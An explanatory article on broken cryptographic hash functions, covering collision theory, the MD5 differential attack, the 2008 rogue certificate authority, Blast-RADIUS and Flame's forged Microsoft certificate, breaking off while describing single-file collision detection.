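# Broken cryptographic hash functions and how long cryptographic primitives last

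## What a cryptographic hash promises

A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string of bits called the digest. It has no secret key, so anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same digest. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Flipping a single bit of the input should change about half the bits of the digest. People use digests to check downloads, sign documents and find out whether an archived file has changed. In each case the digest stands in for the file, which is safe only as long as nobody can produce a different file with the same digest.

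Some hash functions that specialists once trusted have failed. The best-known are MD5, which the cryptographer Ron Rivest designed in the early 1990s, and SHA-1, a US government standard from 1995. Their history matters to anyone who wants to rely on a digest for a long time. Suppose a developer today records the SHA-256 digest of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Centuries later, somebody computes the digest of a file that is supposedly the same model, and the two digests match. Whether the match shows that the file is unaltered depends on whether the danger was accidental corruption or deliberate forgery.

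### Random damage and deliberate forgery

Engineers use error-detecting codes to catch errors caused by decaying disks and noisy transmission lines. The most common is CRC-32, which treats the bits of a file as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and keeps the 32-bit remainder as a checksum. Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015), in *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, worked out which errors such codes are certain to catch. CRC-32 detects every burst of errors that spans 32 bits or fewer. It also detects every pair of flipped bits in data of up to 4,294,967,292 bits, or about half a gigabyte. A large weights file is longer than that, so CRC-32 could miss a few pairs of flipped bits. When data is heavily damaged, CRC-32 misses about one case in 2^32, or one in four billion.

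A cryptographic hash function offers no guarantees of this kind. Koopman and colleagues model it as a perfect random mixer, which could miss even one flipped bit, with a probability of 1 in 2^k for a k-bit digest. For 256 bits that is roughly 1 in 10^77, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't matter in practice.

The real difference appears when somebody alters the file on purpose. Stigge, Plötz and colleagues (2006), in *Reversing CRC*, showed that a forger can change a file at will and then restore its old CRC-32 by setting four consecutive bytes at any chosen place. The reason is that the code is linear. Apart from some fixed constants,

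c(x ⊕ y) = c(x) ⊕ c(y),

where c is the checksum and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 wherever they differ. A forger can therefore calculate what any change will do to the checksum from the change alone, and then solve for the four bytes that cancel it. No searching is necessary.

WEP, an early security protocol for Wi-Fi, relied on CRC-32 to stop tampering. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner showed in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* that an attacker could flip chosen bits in an encrypted packet and correct the encrypted checksum to match, without having the key or decrypting the packet. Some of their attacks would have worked with any keyless checksum, even one far stronger than CRC-32, because an attacker who can write a new message can also compute its checksum. A strong hash function therefore helps against forgery only if the attacker can't replace the digest.

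### Collisions, second preimages and preimages

According to *Hash Functions*, a reference page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an approved hash function should resist three kinds of attack. The attacks differ in how much freedom the attacker has.

In a collision attack, the attacker looks for two different files with the same digest and chooses both. A swindler might draft two contracts that share a digest, one harmless and one ruinous, and ask the victim to sign the harmless one. Digital signature schemes sign the digest rather than the document, so the signature is also valid for the ruinous contract. Mironov (2005), in *Hash functions*, calls a practical collision attack "devastating" for any scheme that signs digests.

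A second preimage is a different file with the same hash as a file somebody else has already chosen. In *Computer Security*, Jacobs and Daemen (2017) give the example of Alice and Bob, who sign a printed hash of their 300,000-euro contract and leave it with a notary. If Bob can then create a 500,000-euro version with the same hash, he can sue Alice using the notary's paper as evidence.

A preimage is any file that produces a given digest. An attacker looking for one starts with only the digest. For instance, websites often store digests of their users' passwords instead of the passwords themselves. A thief who copies the list can log in with any string that hashes to a stored value, even if it isn't the original password.

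Every second preimage is also a collision, since it gives two files with the same digest. A function that resists collisions must therefore resist second preimages, but the converse fails, because it may be easy to find some colliding pair and still infeasible to match a particular file. The exact relations depend on the definitions. Rogaway and Shrimpton (2004), in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, distinguish seven versions of the three notions and work out which imply which. In practice, as Mironov puts it, collision resistance is the "hardest to satisfy and easiest to breach". To replace archived weights without changing the digest, a later attacker needs a second preimage, while whoever prepared the original file could have made a colliding pair in advance.

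### What brute force costs

No hash function can avoid collisions. Bellare and Rogaway illustrate this with SHA-1, whose digests have 160 bits. There are 2^256 messages of 256 bits but only 2^160 digests, so an enormous number of messages must share a digest. A hash function's security can therefore come only from the difficulty of finding collisions. Brute force, which means trying inputs until one works, sets an upper limit on that difficulty for every function.

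Each trial in a search for a preimage has one chance in 2^n of hitting a given n-bit digest, so the attacker should expect to make about 2^n trials. Finding a second preimage takes about as many trials if the function has no internal structure to exploit.

Collisions are far cheaper, because the attacker does not care which digest the two files share. Among q files there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has one chance in 2^n of matching. The number of pairs grows with the square of q. The probability that no pair matches is about e^(−q²/2^(n+1)), which falls to one half when q reaches

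q ≈ 1.2 × 2^(n/2).

This is called the birthday paradox. A group of 23 people contains 253 pairs, and the odds that some two share a birthday are slightly better than even (1.2 × √365 is about 23). The chance that one of 22 people shares a particular outsider's birthday is only about 6 percent. Collisions are easier to find than second preimages for the same reason, because any two inputs with matching hashes form a collision, while a second preimage must match the hash of one given input.

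The attacker can find a collision without storing 2^(n/2) digests. Mironov points to a method that uses almost no memory but takes somewhat more computing. The attacker feeds each digest back in as the next input. Since there are finitely many digests, the sequence must eventually enter a loop. The point where it enters has two predecessors, one outside the loop and one inside it, and those are two different inputs with the same digest.

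| Digest length | Example | Trials for a collision | Trials for a preimage or second preimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | MD5 | 2^64 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19 | 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 |
| 160 bits | SHA-1 | 2^80 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 | 2^160 ≈ 1.5 × 10^48 |
| 256 bits | SHA-256 | 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 | 2^256 ≈ 1.2 × 10^77 |
| 512 bits | SHA-512 | 2^256 ≈ 1.2 × 10^77 | 2^512 ≈ 1.3 × 10^154 |

An installation that computes 10^18 digests a second would get through 2^64 trials in 18 seconds and 2^80 in two weeks, but 2^128 would take it about 11 trillion years. MD5's 128-bit digest was therefore always too short to prevent collisions for long, even with a flawless design, though it would be more than long enough to resist brute-force preimage attacks. NIST gives SHA-256 the strengths in the table, except that it lowers the second-preimage strength for very long files. It puts SHA-1's collision strength below 80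 bits because cryptanalysts have found attacks faster than brute force.

### How the digest is built, block by block

MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 all use the Merkle–Damgård construction, named after the cryptographers Ralph Merkle and Ivan Damgård. It reduces hashing a file of any length to hashing one small block at a time.

1. Pad the file and cut it into blocks M1, M2 and so on, of 512 bits each in these three functions. The padding at the end includes the length of the file.
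2. Take a fixed public constant as the starting value h0.
3. Put h0 and the first block through the compression function C, which scrambles the two together in many rounds (64 in MD5, 80 in SHA-1) and gives a short output h1, the chaining value.
4. Do the same with h1 and the second block, and carry on to the end, so that at every step h_i = C(h_(i−1), M_i).
5. The chaining value after the last block is the digest.

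Hashing a 100-gigabyte weights file takes about 1.6 billion of these steps. At each step, the only information kept about the earlier blocks is a chaining value of 128, 160 or 256 bits.

With this plan, a designer only has to make C collision resistant to make the whole function collision resistant, because any collision in the whole function contains a collision in C. If two different files have the same digest, the last outputs of C are equal. If the inputs to that last step differ, they are a collision in C. If they are the same, then the chaining values one step earlier are also equal, and the same argument applies to that step. Since the files differ somewhere, working backwards must eventually reach a step where the inputs differ. The last block includes the length so that files of different lengths already differ there.

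The same chain also helps the attacker. If two files of equal length, each a whole number of blocks, reach the same chaining value, the attacker can add the same ending to both and their digests will match. Each later step has the same two inputs in both files, so it produces the same chaining value. One such collision therefore gives the attacker another colliding pair for every ending they add.

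Mironov uses this to counter the argument that collisions are harmless because the colliding strings are gibberish. An attacker can write the opening of a document, compute the resulting chaining value, find two colliding blocks that start from that value, and then add the same continuation after each block. The gibberish is now a small part of two long, meaningful files. Magnus Daum and Stefan Lucks did this with MD5 in 2005, using PostScript, a page-description language that allows conditional instructions. Each file contained the same two sets of instructions, and the colliding block determined which set the printer carried out.

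In 2004 Antoine Joux observed that an attacker who finds k collisions in a row, each starting from the chaining value left by the last, can choose either block at each of the k positions and so has 2^k files with the same digest. This weakens the precaution of recording digests from two different functions. If each digest is n bits long, n/2 such collisions in the first function give the attacker 2^(n/2) files with the same first digest, enough for a birthday search for a collision in the second. With two 128-bit digests, the attack takes fewer than 2^71 trials if one of the functions uses the chain, compared with the 2^128 expected for a 256-bit digest.

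### What "broken" means

By the convention that Mironov reports, cryptanalysts, the researchers who look for such attacks, call a hash function broken as soon as somebody shows that an attack beats brute force, even if the function remains good enough for some purposes. In 2005, the best collision attack on SHA-1 needed about 2^63 trials instead of 2^80, or some 130,000 times fewer, but nobody had yet run it. This was a theoretical break. A break becomes practical when someone carries out the attack, or could do so at a known cost. A useful forgery also requires two files that open properly and differ in a way that profits the forger, though the shared-ending property often makes it possible to produce them with little extra work.

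Some attacks fall short of a break and do not endanger any file, but still cast doubt on a function's design. Researchers often attack a version of a function with some of its steps removed, to see how much security margin is left. In 2005 they could find collisions in SHA-1 reduced from 80 steps to 58 with about 2^33 trials. Other attacks find collisions in the compression function that depend on chaining values an attacker could not produce in real use.

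Which property has failed matters just as much. Albertini and Stevens, in an online guide to hash collisions, say that an ordinary computer can make two different files with the same MD5 digest in a few seconds, but that one cannot make a file match the MD5 digest of another, existing file. MD5 is thus thoroughly broken for collisions but, as far as practical attacks go, still unbroken for second preimages.

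Nobody has proved that any hash function in practical use is secure in any of these senses. The backwards argument above shows only that the hash function resists collisions if the compression function C does, and nobody has proved that C does. Some functions come closer to having a proof. One computes H(x) = g^x mod N, where N is the product of two unknown primes, and anyone who could find collisions in it could also factor N. This proof of security still assumes that factoring is hard, which is unproved. Such functions are also orders of magnitude slower than MD5 or SHA-256, which is why Mironov finds them mostly in theoretical papers.

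It is also hard to state what a proof of collision resistance would prove. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that for any fixed hash function, a short, fast program that prints a collision certainly exists, because colliding strings exist and a program can have two of them written into it. The claim that no efficient program can find a collision is therefore false. People who make it mean that nobody knows how to write such a program. Rogaway shows how to build sound theorems on that basis, by giving an explicit procedure that turns any successful attack on, say, a signature scheme into a collision in the underlying hash function. Anyone who trusts the hash function then has good reason to trust the scheme. Trust in the hash function itself still rests on the failure of capable people to break it, and Mironov notes that until 2004 MD5 and SHA-1 both appeared to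 have passed that test.

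## MD5: from standard to forged certificate authority, 1992 to 2008

Ron Rivest designed MD5 to replace MD4, a hash function he had proposed in 1990. He published it in April 1992 as RFC 1321, part of the numbered series that internet engineers use for their specifications. In that document, *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm*, Rivest (1992) explained that people were perhaps adopting MD4 faster than the existing reviews justified, and that its exceptional speed put it "at the edge" of what cryptanalysts might break. MD5 was slightly slower and more cautiously designed, with four rounds of scrambling where MD4 had three, a different constant in every step, and a change that made the effect of a flipped bit spread faster. Rivest conjectured that no attack on MD5 would beat brute force, but added that the algorithm was relatively new and warranted further analysis.

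Internet specifications of the 1990s used MD5 to check the contents of messages (1993), to authenticate internet packets (1995) and to protect routing updates (1997), according to ICIR's *Information on MD5*. Speed was part of MD5's appeal, even after stronger functions arrived. In one set of measurements that Mironov reports, a Pentium III processor took 7.2 cycles per byte to compute MD5 and 56 to compute SHA-256.

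In 1993, Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers gave the first warning about MD5 when they found a collision in its compression function. The collision required two different starting chaining values, whereas every MD5 computation starts from the same fixed one. In 1996, Hans Dobbertin found a collision that required only one chaining value, but he had to choose that value, and it was not the one MD5 uses. Neither result produced two files with the same MD5 digest, but they removed the best theoretical reason for trusting MD5, the Merkle–Damgård argument, which works only if the compression function resists collisions.

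In August 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues presented a real collision, a pair of 128-byte messages, at the Crypto conference in Santa Barbara. They did not at first explain how they had found it. Financial Cryptography's *How to Break MD5 and Other Hash Functions* (2005) reported that by March 2005 Wang's team could produce a collision in an hour on an IBM supercomputer, while the Czech cryptographer Vlastimil Klima, who was trying to reconstruct the method, needed eight hours on a 1.6 GHz laptop.

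### How the differential attack works

Wang's method follows two messages through the hash function at once and keeps track of how they differ. It exploits the way MD5's compression function handles each 512-bit block. The function cuts the block into sixteen words of 32 bits, numbered 0 to 15, and the chaining value into four. It then runs through 64 steps, numbered 0 to 63. Each step computes a new 32-bit value Q from the previous four:

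Q(t+1) = Q(t) + rot[ f(Q(t), Q(t−1), Q(t−2)) + Q(t−3) + K(t) + W(t) ].

W(t) is one of the message words and K(t) is a fixed constant. The function f combines three values bit by bit, and rot shifts the bits of the sum left by a set number of places, moving those that fall off the left end to the right. All additions are modulo 2^32, so any carry past the top bit is dropped. The steps are grouped into four rounds of sixteen, and each round has its own f and uses every message word once. After the last round, MD5 adds the old chaining value to the result.

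The attacker first chooses a small difference between the two messages. In *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5*, Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues use a difference very similar to Wang's. Only four of the sixteen words differ: word 2 by 2^8, word 11 by 2^15, and words 4 and 14 by 2^31, the top bit.

Next, the attacker looks for a path by which these differences cancel. Since each word comes back in every round, they have to cancel repeatedly. In the third round, for example, the two computations agree until step 34, when word 11 introduces its difference of 2^15. That step's rotation of 16 places moves the difference to the top bit. In step 35, word 14 adds another 2^31. In this round f is the exclusive-or of the three latest values, so its output also differs by 2^31. The two differences add up to 2^32, which is zero modulo 2^32, so the step adds no new difference. Top-bit differences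 go on cancelling in pairs until step 47, where word 2 introduces 2^8. A rotation of 23 places turns this into 2^31, which removes the difference from the newest value. Three steps later the older values have dropped out of the calculation, and the computations agree again from step 51 to step 59.

A path like this holds only if certain bits have the right values, so the attacker's third task is to write down those conditions. In the first round, f works as a conditional: it outputs the bit from Y where X has a 1 and the bit from Z where X has a 0. Suppose the inputs to f in the two computations differ only in one bit of Y. The difference passes through f if the matching bit of X is 1 and vanishes if it is 0, so an attacker who wants it to vanish requires that bit of X to be 0. Other conditions control how far carries travel when MD5 adds two numbers.

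Finally, the attacker modifies the message until it meets the conditions. This is easy in the first sixteen steps, because each step uses a message word for the first time. The attacker can choose a value of Q(t+1) that satisfies the conditions and solve the equation above for W(t). After that, all sixteen words are fixed, and changing them to meet a later condition may break an earlier one. Wang's team and Klima found changes that meet some of the later conditions without breaking earlier ones. The attacker has to keep trying until the remaining conditions are met by chance. In the path of Stevens and colleagues, steps 29 to 63 go as planned about once in 2^14.5 tries, or about 23,000.

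The attacker needs two pairs of blocks for a full collision. In the first pair, message words 4, 11 and 2 are used again in the last few steps and leave a small difference in the chaining value. The second pair follows its own differential path and cancels this difference. The whole attack takes about 2^16 (roughly 65,000) calls to the compression function.

### Identical-prefix and chosen-prefix collisions

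Wang's attack works from any chaining value that both messages share, so the colliding blocks C and C′ can stand between any common beginning P and any common ending S:

MD5(P ‖ C ‖ S) = MD5(P ‖ C′ ‖ S),

where ‖ joins two strings. This is an identical-prefix collision. The two files are the same except for 128 bytes of what looks like noise, over which the attacker has little control. To make them mean different things, the attacker needs a trick like the PostScript forgery of Daum and Lucks.

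In a chosen-prefix collision the beginnings can be different too:

MD5(P ‖ C ‖ S) = MD5(P′ ‖ C′ ‖ S).

Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger worked out how to do this for MD5 in 2006 and 2007. Two unrelated beginnings produce chaining values with no useful relation between them. The attacker first runs a birthday search, trying different short strings after each beginning until the difference between the chaining values has a form that known paths can handle. Several pairs of blocks then remove that difference piece by piece. Each pair needs a new path to fit the remaining difference, so the researchers had to write software to construct the paths.

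Chosen-prefix collisions take more computation, but they make forgery far easier. The prefixes P and P′ can be two contracts with different sums, or two identity documents with different names. The noise no longer has to create the meaningful difference between the documents, so it can sit anywhere a reader or a program will overlook it.

A website's certificate is a short file that ties the site's name to its public key and is signed by a company called a certificate authority. In 2005 Lenstra, de Weger and Wang made two certificates with the same MD5 digest by hiding the colliding blocks in the public keys, which look random. The two files had to begin with the same data, so both certificates named the same owner and were of little use for fraud. In 2007 Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger made a pair that named different owners.

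Stevens and colleagues compiled the falling cost of both attacks, counted in calls to the compression function:

| Year | Identical-prefix collision | Chosen-prefix collision |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2004 | 2^64 (brute force) | 2^64 (brute force) |
| 2004 | 2^40 | |
| 2005 | 2^37 | |
| 2006 | 2^32 | 2^49 |
| 2007 | 2^25 | 2^42 |
| 2008 | 2^21 | |
| 2009 | 2^16 | 2^39 |

Between 2004 and 2009, the number of operations needed to find an identical-prefix collision fell by a factor of about 17 million. The table gives operations, not hours, so none of this drop comes from faster computers. In 2009, Stevens and colleagues reported at the Crypto conference that finding such a collision took less than a second on one core of a PC.

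### The rogue certificate authority

Web browsers come with a list of certificate authorities and accept any certificate that one of them has signed. An authority can also sign a certificate that lets its holder sign certificates for others, which makes the holder an authority too. A field in each certificate reads "CA = TRUE" for an authority and "CA = FALSE" for an ordinary website. In *MD5 considered harmful today*, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) describe how they bought an ordinary website certificate and moved its signature to a certificate that made them an authority.

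In July 2008 the team began looking for certificate authorities that still signed MD5 digests. They collected more than 100,000 certificates from the web in a week. About 30,000 of these came from authorities that the Firefox browser accepted, and about 9,000 of those used MD5. Six authorities had issued such certificates that year, but 97 percent of the 9,000 came from one brand, RapidSSL.

To compute a chosen-prefix collision, an attacker must know in advance exactly how both messages begin. Near the start of a certificate, the authority fills in a serial number and a validity period, which an outsider normally can't predict. At RapidSSL both were predictable, because its automated system numbered certificates in sequence and issued each one exactly six seconds after the customer clicked the last button. It usually issued 800 to 1,000 certificates between a Thursday night and a Sunday night.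 The team could buy a certificate on Thursday to learn the current serial number, pick a number about 1,000 higher and a time on Sunday, and compute a collision for them over the weekend. On Sunday evening they would buy more certificates to bring the counter to one short of the target about 30 seconds before the chosen time.

Everything after the collision also had to be identical in both certificates, so the rogue certificate needed its "CA = TRUE" before that point. To make room, the team gave the website a deliberately long joke name in the real certificate. The rogue certificate used the same space for a short name, a small public key and "CA = TRUE". The collision data ran from byte 500 to byte 703. In the real certificate, these bytes were part of the website's public key. In the rogue certificate, they fell within a comment field that browsers ignore, which the team called a "tumor".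 This field also held a copy of everything that followed in the real certificate, including its "CA = FALSE", which had no effect there.

RapidSSL also required proof that the customer held the private key for the matching public key. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two primes, and only someone who knows the primes can supply the proof. The collision and the padding before it had already fixed 1,840 of the number's 2,048 bits, so the team tried values for the last 208 bits until the whole number was a product of two primes they knew. This took a few minutes on a PC.

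The hardest mathematical problem was the 2,048-bit limit on the key. The 2007 method typically used eleven pairs of blocks and produced 8,192-bit keys, which authorities might refuse. A 2,048-bit key had room for only three pairs. Stevens and colleagues calculated that finding a three-pair collision with the old method would take about 50 days on their hardware, and that a faster variant would need more than a petabyte of memory. No one could predict a serial number 50 days ahead. So they developed a larger family of paths, which let each pair of blocks remove more of the difference and cut the computation to about a day.

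They ran the birthday search on a cluster of about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles at EPFL, a university in Lausanne. Each console did the work of about 40 ordinary processor cores. The search took about 18 hours and 30 gigabytes of memory, and computing the colliding blocks took another three to ten hours on a PC. The total was roughly 2^51 calls to the compression function, far more than the 2^39 listed in the table for a collision of any length.

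The team's attempts failed on the first three weekends. Some certificates came back with a timestamp one second too late, and sometimes another customer took the serial number the team was waiting for. On the fourth weekend, at the start of November 2008, RapidSSL issued certificate number 643015 at the expected second. Its signature was also valid for the rogue certificate. RapidSSL charged $45 for a certificate but allowed twenty free reissues, so the team had spent $657 on certificates.

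With the rogue certificate, Sotirov and colleagues could have impersonated any secure website to anyone using a common browser, if they could redirect the victim's traffic. The attack would have worked regardless of which authority had certified the real site or which hash function that authority had used. The rogue certificate would also have been hard to revoke, because the file had no room for the address where a browser looks up revocations. As a precaution, the team dated the certificate to August 2004, so that browsers would treat it as expired, and kept its private key secret.

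The researchers announced the result in Berlin on December 30, 2008. They had hidden their identities from Verisign, which owned RapidSSL, for fear that it would go to court to stop the talk. Verisign stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates almost immediately. It promised to drop MD5 from all its website certificates by the end of January 2009 and offered customers free replacements. TC TrustCenter, another of the six authorities, said that the attack would not have worked on its certificates, which had random serial numbers, but that it had begun replacing those that used MD5. The US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, advised against using MD5 "in any capacity". By June 2009 the major authorities had stopped using MD5, and the researchers published their code.

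### Were collisions alone harmless?

This happened more than four years after Wang's collision. Stevens and colleagues write that some authorities had been unaware of the danger, while others had kept MD5 deliberately because they thought an attack would be too difficult. There were good reasons to think so, because the colliding blocks were gibberish, an attacker had to prepare both files, and a signer usually added details that the attacker could not predict.

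The first of these obstacles had gone by 2005, when researchers put the gibberish into public keys. The third, the need to predict a serial number, remained in 2007. The researchers had not shortened the keys in their colliding certificates because predicting a serial number a day ahead "sounded preposterous". Whether that was possible turned out to depend on how one company numbered its certificates. Nothing about MD5 itself had protected RapidSSL's customers. Authorities that relied on unpredictable serial numbers could not control whether their competitors used them too, and one careless authority was enough to endanger every website.

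An attacker has to prepare both files in a collision, which limits what the attack can do. Nobody could take an honest website's existing certificate and make a second one with the same MD5 hash, because that would require a second-preimage attack. Sotirov and colleagues therefore told website owners with MD5 certificates that they didn't need to do anything.

But this is little comfort to the person who receives a file. In 2008 the attackers wrote both certificates and could have deceived web users with the rogue one. A user who received an MD5 certificate could not easily tell whether its maker had prepared another with the same hash. The date on the certificate did not help, because a forger can write any date into the rogue file. Sotirov and colleagues therefore asked whether authorities should revoke all existing MD5 certificates. They left the question open because fraud seemed unlikely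 and replacing so many certificates would be expensive, though they could not rule out that someone else had already carried out such an attack. In 2012 investigators found that the Flame spyware used a Microsoft signature forged with an MD5 collision.

A certificate authority could easily block the attack without replacing MD5 by putting enough random bits near the start of the certificate. The attacker then cannot compute the chaining value from which the collision has to begin. Random serial numbers do this, and German law already required them for certain certificates. Sotirov and colleagues accepted that the measure works but called it a band-aid, because the certificate format had a suitable field only by luck.

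### Blast-RADIUS

Getting MD5 out of website certificates required action from a handful of companies, but removing it from protocols built into equipment has been much harder. RADIUS, a protocol from the early 1990s, is the usual way for routers, corporate Wi-Fi networks and virtual private networks to check logins with a central server. The device sends a request, and the server accepts or rejects it. To show that the answer is genuine, the server attaches an MD5 digest computed from the answer, a random number in the request, and a secret it shares with the device.

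Wang's collision did not seem to threaten RADIUS. Security Boulevard's *‘Blast-RADIUS’ Critical Bug Blows Up IT Vacation Plans* (2024) quotes the view that nobody had thought MD5 collisions could be exploited in the protocol. In *RADIUS/UDP Considered Harmful* (2024), Goldberg, Haller and colleagues used them to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Their attacker sits on the network between the device and the server.

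1. The attacker tries to log in with the name of a privileged user and any wrong password, and intercepts the device's request.
2. The attacker predicts how the server's rejection will begin, writes the beginning of the acceptance they would like instead, and computes a chosen-prefix collision between the two.
3. They add the rejection's half of the collision data to the request, in a field that the server copies into its answer, and send the request on.
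4. The server rejects the password. Its answer now contains the collision data, and it attaches the digest.
5. The attacker replaces the rejection with the acceptance and its half of the collision data, and leaves the digest as it was.

The device accepts the digest because the secret is hashed last. The secret is therefore the common suffix S of a chosen-prefix collision. The digests match whatever S is, so the attack works without the attacker learning the secret.

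Each request contains a new random number, so the attacker has to compute the collision while the login is waiting. Goldberg and colleagues reduced the time to less than five minutes. In 2008, a cluster of game consoles had needed most of a day to compute the collision for the rogue certificate.

The attack first succeeded in practice in January 2024, according to *vulnerability demonstrated in radiusudp network protocol*, an account by CWI, the Dutch research institute where Stevens works. The team then spent months helping manufacturers prepare before the flaw became public in July. ScienceBlog reported that more than 90 manufacturers took part.

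*Deprecating Insecure Practices in RADIUS* (DeKok, 2026) traces doubts about MD5 on the RADIUS working group's mailing list back to 1996. The group later added a stronger check called Message-Authenticator, but made it optional. In 2011 the internet's standards body declared MD5 unacceptable wherever collision resistance matters. A review of RADIUS followed but did not change the protocol.

Message-Authenticator is now the main short-term remedy. It also uses MD5, but in a construction called HMAC, which adds the secret both before and after the message. An attacker without the secret doesn't know the chaining value, so they cannot start looking for a collision. According to the researchers' website, Blast-RADIUS, all makers of RADIUS servers have released updates that put this check first in every answer. This position also prevents the attacker from predicting how the answer begins, as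 a random serial number does in a certificate.

The protection is complete only if both sides require the check. DeKok's draft standard requires new devices to send it with every login request. It also recommends that the settings for rejecting messages without the check be off by default, because many older devices never send it. Some will never get an update because their manufacturers have stopped supporting them or gone out of business. The protection also covers only logins. Lee, Qiao and Yao, in *RADIUS Accounting Considered Harmful*, extended the attack to the messages that RADIUS uses to record usage and billing.

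The lasting solution is to send all RADIUS traffic through TLS, the encryption that protects websites, and to stop relying on MD5. DeKok's draft would require TLS or similar protection outside secure networks and forbid any new cryptography specific to RADIUS. The working group had planned to finish the document by January 2024, but DeKok was still revising it in July 2026. Even with the new rules, he expects the old, unencrypted form of RADIUS to remain in wide use for many years.

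## Flame: a forged Microsoft signature, 2012

Flame was an espionage program that infected Windows computers in the Middle East, most of them in Iran. It spread with the help of a forged certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. Its creators had carried out the forgery by the end of 2010. It was similar to the 2008 forgery of a certificate authority, but the 2008 team took care that nobody could misuse theirs. According to Stevens's *Counter-cryptanalysis*, Flame seems to have been the first malicious use of a chosen-prefix collision.

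Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, announced the discovery of Flame on May 28, 2012, together with CrySyS Lab in Budapest and Iran's computer emergency team. Kaspersky had found it while searching, at the request of a United Nations agency, for another program that was deleting data across the region. Securelist's *The Flame*, which Kaspersky published that day, describes a toolkit of about 20 modules, totaling almost 20 megabytes. It could record keystrokes, screenshots, network traffic and sound from the computer's microphone. Kaspersky was sure that Flame had been in use since February or March 2010. Information Age's *US and Israel built Flame as well as Stuxnet* reported that the Iranian team had tried 43 antivirus products and none detected it.

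Kaspersky found nothing in Flame's code that pointed to a particular country, but had no doubt that a state had paid for it. In June 2012, Nakashima, Miller and Tate reported in *U.S., Israel developed Flame computer virus to slow Iranian nuclear efforts* that, according to unnamed Western officials, the United States and Israel had jointly developed Flame to gather intelligence on Iran's nuclear program.

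### The false Windows update

Flame could infect fully patched Windows 7 computers, so Kaspersky at first suspected an unknown flaw in Windows. Securelist's *‘Gadget’ in the middle* reports that Flame infected them by posing as Windows Update.

Many Windows computers are set to automatically find a proxy, a machine that relays their web traffic, by asking the local network for a machine called "wpad". A computer infected with Flame answered with its own address and became the proxy for other computers on the network. When one of them looked for Windows updates, the infected computer intercepted the request and offered an update called "Desktop Gadget Platform", which then downloaded the rest of Flame.

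Encryption did not prevent this, because Windows Update fell back to an unencrypted connection when an encrypted one failed. The remaining safeguard was the digital signature on the update. Flame's operators had signed their update on December 28, 2010, with a certificate that led back to Microsoft.

### From license to signing certificate

The certificate came from Microsoft's licensing system for Terminal Services, which lets many people work on one central Windows server. Companies that used Terminal Services had to activate a license server, which sent Microsoft a public key and automatically received a certificate for it. The certificate was meant only for checking licenses, but Microsoft had not restricted it to that use. Its chain of signatures ended at the Microsoft Root Authority, which Windows trusted. Microsoft (2012) acknowledged that customers could therefore sign programs as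 if they were Microsoft.

On versions of Windows older than Vista, this was all an attacker needed. Newer versions rejected the license certificates because, according to Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012), each one contained a field called "Microsoft Hydra" that Microsoft had marked as critical. Software must reject a certificate if it does not recognize a critical field, and the certificate checks in Vista and later did not recognize this one. The attackers could not simply delete the field, because that would change the certificate's digest and invalidate the signature.

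Because the signature covered an MD5 digest, the attackers could prepare two certificates with the same digest. One was an ordinary license certificate with the Hydra field. The other had no Hydra field, named its holder as "MS" and could be used to sign code for every version of Windows. Microsoft's automated system signed the license certificate, and the attackers copied its signature to the other.

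The attackers hid the leftover data much as the 2008 team had. They put the collision data in an obsolete field of the forged certificate, the "issuer unique identifier", which Windows ignores, and made the field long enough to hold the rest of the license certificate, including the Hydra field. In Microsoft's printout, the bytes that normally end an RSA public key come soon after the collision data, so in the license certificate that data was evidently part of the key, as it had been at RapidSSL.

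### A window of one millisecond

The attackers had to know the license certificate's serial number and validity period before they could compute the collision. Alexander Sotirov, one of the leaders of the 2008 team, found a few license certificates from 2010 and 2011 on the web and worked out how Microsoft had numbered them. *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* (Sotirov, 2012) explains that each serial number combined the number of milliseconds since the server had last started, a fixed number for the certificate authority, and a counter that rose by one with each certificate. The counter stood at 8 on February 23, 2010 and at 959,203 on January 9, 2011.

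The attackers could bring the counter to the value they wanted by requesting more certificates, while the clock was harder to match. Each certificate revealed the clock's current value, so they could calculate what it would show at any later moment, but Microsoft's server had to process their request in exactly the right millisecond. Other work on the server or a slight network delay would spoil the attempt, and they would need a new collision for the next one. At RapidSSL the window had been a full second, and the team had still failed on three weekends.

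Sotirov estimated that the forgery cost 10 to 100 times as much as the one in 2008. The 2008 forgery would have cost about $20,000 on rented Amazon computers, according to Computerwoche's *Flame crypto attack was very hard to pull off, security researcher says*, so his estimate for Flame comes to between $200,000 and $2 million. Goodin (2012) reported the lower figure in *Flame's crypto attack may have needed $200,000 worth of compute power*. In the Computerwoche article, Marc Stevens objected that Sotirov had assumed each attempt cost as much as in 2008, although nobody yet knew how Flame's attackers had computed the collision. Stevens later found out roughly what one collision had cost, but the total is still unknown because the number of attempts is.

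### Detecting a collision from one file

Nobody has found the license certificate that Microsoft signed. Researchers had only the forged one, and detecting a collision normally requires comparing both files. In 2008, however, Stevens had written a program that could detect a collision from a single file. He calls the approach counter-cryptanalysis because it detects an attack from the traces the attack leaves.

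The program exploits two habits of the known attacks on MD5. Cryptanalysts have found only a small number of differences between message blocks that lead to an affordable collision. And in every published attack there is some step at which the two computations agree completely, or differ only in the top bit of each working value. In the path described in the last section, for example, they agree from step 51 to step 59. Someone who has one file can therefore guess what the other looked like, one block at a time:

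1. Hash the file as usual and, for each block, note the four working values at a suitable step, such as step 44.
2. Add one of the known differences to the block. The result is a guess at the corresponding block of the missing file.
3. Assume that the missing file had the same working values at that step, or the same values with their top bits flipped.
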